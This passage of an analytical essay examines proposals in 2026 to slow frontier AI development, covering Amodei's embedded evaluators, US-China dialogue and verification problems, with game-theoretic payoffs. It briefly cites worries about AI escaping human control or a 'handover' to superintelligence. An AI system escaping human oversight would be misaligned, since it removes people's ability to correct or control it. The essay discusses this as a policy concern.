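- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others. Amodei compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
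- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also insisted that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

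The other executives replied briefly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman had accepted the step a company can take alone, and Musk had committed to nothing.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. In August he had written about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a remark that Rendall and colleagues quote. According to ETV Bharat, he implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. A company can delay its own model without having to trust its rivals, but this doesn't slow those rivals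 down.

### Trump, Xi and a dialogue with two names

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, which he thought would lose America its lead, and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* attacked the proposal for the opposite reason. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper calling it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

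Yet the two governments announced talks on AI within two weeks, when Xi Jinping visited the United States. They described the same agreement differently in the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". China's State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and wrote of "AI incidents".

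"Super intelligence" is Trump's replacement for "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes. It covers any AI, including chatbots, and not only what researchers call superintelligence. An American could therefore mistake the White House text for a plan to discuss machines that don't exist yet. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on Trump's term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own text. The difference may do no harm while officials discuss hacking, but it would matter if they tried to limit "superintelligence", because under the American usage the limit could apply to almost every AI product.

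The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States would not put on the brakes. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who confirms that a company follows its own rules does not limit how fast the company develops new models.

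### The meeting in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned talks with China in a speech in November. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each government would also be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi for the third time that year. It isn't clear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting.

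After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader version from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

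The military agreement requires little of either side, since a person who approves a machine's choice in seconds still counts as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. The agreement could still serve as a basis for more precise rules.

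Trump made a larger claim on 20 November. He told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them. This was a change, as he had previously argued that regulation would help China lead. But at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen that week, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

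Both governments kept competing throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in major military decisions, but neither had announced an agreement to develop AI more slowly.

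### Would China keep an agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that an agreement would restrain only the United States. In their view, American companies would obey it because courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not.

On this account, Beijing can be almost certain that Americans would keep their word. In the assurance game, that certainty would lead China to restrain itself too, because joint restraint is worth more than racing alone. The prediction that China would cheat therefore assumes that racing alone is worth more than a joint slowdown. Chinese leaders may see it that way, but the evidence that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, and has not committed itself to reaching AGI first, gives some reason to doubt it.

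Their argument about verification is harder to answer. They say meaningful checks are "almost impossible" against a hostile government, because AI has no equivalent of a missile that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email or part of a protein design, and an inventory would not show which. They add that chips already get past American controls. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services.

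Yet Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which would require the US to track much of the same equipment. Verifying a limit on the largest training runs could be easier than enforcing such a ban, because inspectors would only have to notice a huge concentration of chips and could ignore a few smuggled servers. Automated AI research worries Amodei most, but a limit on it would be much harder to check because a laboratory could do the research inside an ordinary data centre.

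Even imperfect checks can make restraint the better choice. Suppose that when one country races, the other has a 50% chance of finding out early enough to race too, in which case both get 2. In the assurance game, the lone racer's average payoff then falls from 3 to 2.5, while the lone restrainer's rises from 0 to 1. The value of *p* above which restraint is better falls from 2/3 to 0.4. The government whose adviser had lowered its estimate of *p* to 0.5 would now restrain itself.

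In the prisoner's dilemma, the same checks reduce the lone racer's average payoff from 5 to 3.5, less than the 4 that each side gets from joint restraint. Restraint is then at least as good as racing if *p* is 2/3 or more, so the checks turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the chance of detection were below one-third, racing would still be better at every value of *p*. Checks should also raise *p*, because a rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

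The calculation depends on detecting cheating early. Inspectors who took six months to find it might be too late, since Chinese models are only two to eight months behind and progress may be speeding up. Amodei's embedded evaluators could notice a change much sooner, because they would see how a company trains its models. But they were to work in American companies, and Beijing would have to trust them. For Washington to have the same assurance, Chinese laboratories would have to admit evaluators whom Americans trusted.

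In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given the evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. If two American companies that support the idea of giving evaluators access find this hard, a Chinese company is unlikely to open its training systems to foreigners soon.

The best precedents come from the Cold War. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wants a new détente based on AI arms control, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arsenals and nuclear tests after the Cuban missile crisis. Dodge and Hochberg cite Soviet violations, but the treaties may still have been worth having as long as the cheating was too small to decide a war. But if a short lead in AI brought lasting dominance, even a small violation could be disastrous.

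### Who gains if everyone slows down?

Amodei's critics have also asked why the leader of a race should set its pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the proposal, the company was ahead, had told investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion, and was preparing to go public. Common limits could make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. They could also reassure investors that nobody would overtake Anthropic.

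Amodei wrote openly that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This makes the plan easier for American companies and politicians to accept, but harder for anyone else. He answers the charge of self-interest by saying that governments should make the rules. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws, so he opposed the broad pre-emption that others had sought by citing the race.

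Dodge and Hochberg think a slowdown would help China, while *Global Times* says it would keep China behind. Who is right depends on what an agreement limits. A cap on model capability helps the follower, which can keep improving until it reaches the cap, while an equal limit on the speed of improvement preserves the gap. Amodei proposed limits on speed, so the Chinese complaint fits his plan better than the American one does.

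The game above leaves out this problem because it gives both countries 4 for joint restraint. If an agreement fixed China in second place, China might value it at only 2, the same as if both raced. China would then do better by racing, whether the United States restrained itself (3 against 2) or raced (2 against 0). The United States would have to offer something more, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits. Amodei wants to keep restricting chips while seeking an agreement, and also backs tighter measures against copying American models. That protects the American lead if talks fail but reduces what China gains if they succeed. American negotiators could use the controls as leverage only if they were willing to relax some of them.

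In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow down alone, without an agreement, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. In the game, a country far enough ahead would lose little by being the only one to hold back. If its payoff for holding back alone were 2 instead of 0, restraint would be at least as good as racing at every value of *p* in the assurance game.

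The measured American lead of two to eight months would not cover the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain if Chinese developers kept improving at their present speed. They might not, because some of them train their models on answers from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them too. The American government could test this by trying a short delay and watching whether Chinese progress slowed, which would sacrifice much less than promising a long delay.

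### Does "pacing" replace the race?

"Pacing" is a term from running, where it means controlling one's speed while staying in the race. In his November essay, Amodei still openly describes AI development as a contest. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also calls his strategy for the industry a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be safe.

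Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead, without explaining which abilities the lead would consist of, how large it would be or how it would become military domination. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI is becoming powerful enough to escape human control while assuming that the United States would control it after winning. Amodei can answer that careful developers are more likely to keep control than careless ones, but this is a reason to want careful developers in front only if they can stay there without giving up their caution.

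Mowshowitz suggests asking Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would show how much of his position depends on the race. Someone who objects to a pause only because of China should say yes. Amodei has two other objections: AI promises great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. If those are enough for him to reject even a universal pause, China is not the main obstacle. Randall Forsberg was clearer on this point when she proposed the nuclear freeze, because she asked both superpowers to stop.

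Some people have changed their language more than Amodei has. Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in a January 2025 newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote in a November 2026 essay that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. The danger he described would be the same whichever country built the machine. He asked researchers to act differently, but VOA does not report that he asked anyone to slow down.

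Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing proposes keeping the competition but managing risks separately from it. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she argues that describing AI as a race makes officials suspicious of even precautions, and that a malfunctioning AI system could then look like an attack. She recommends small steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises that simulate accidents, and a way to communicate about incidents. She also suggests talks about terminology, which might help the governments, since their new dialogue has two names.

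The governments have begun to do some of this, and Bessent defended the military agreement in similar terms, saying it had "nothing to do with competition". An incident channel doesn't require either side to give up its lead, and both gain if each knows when the other's cyberattack was an accident. Washington and Beijing can therefore set up a hotline while each says it is racing. A slowdown would limit the abilities in which they compete, so to agree on one they would also have to believe that they could detect cheating in time, or that there was little to gain from racing while the other slowed down.
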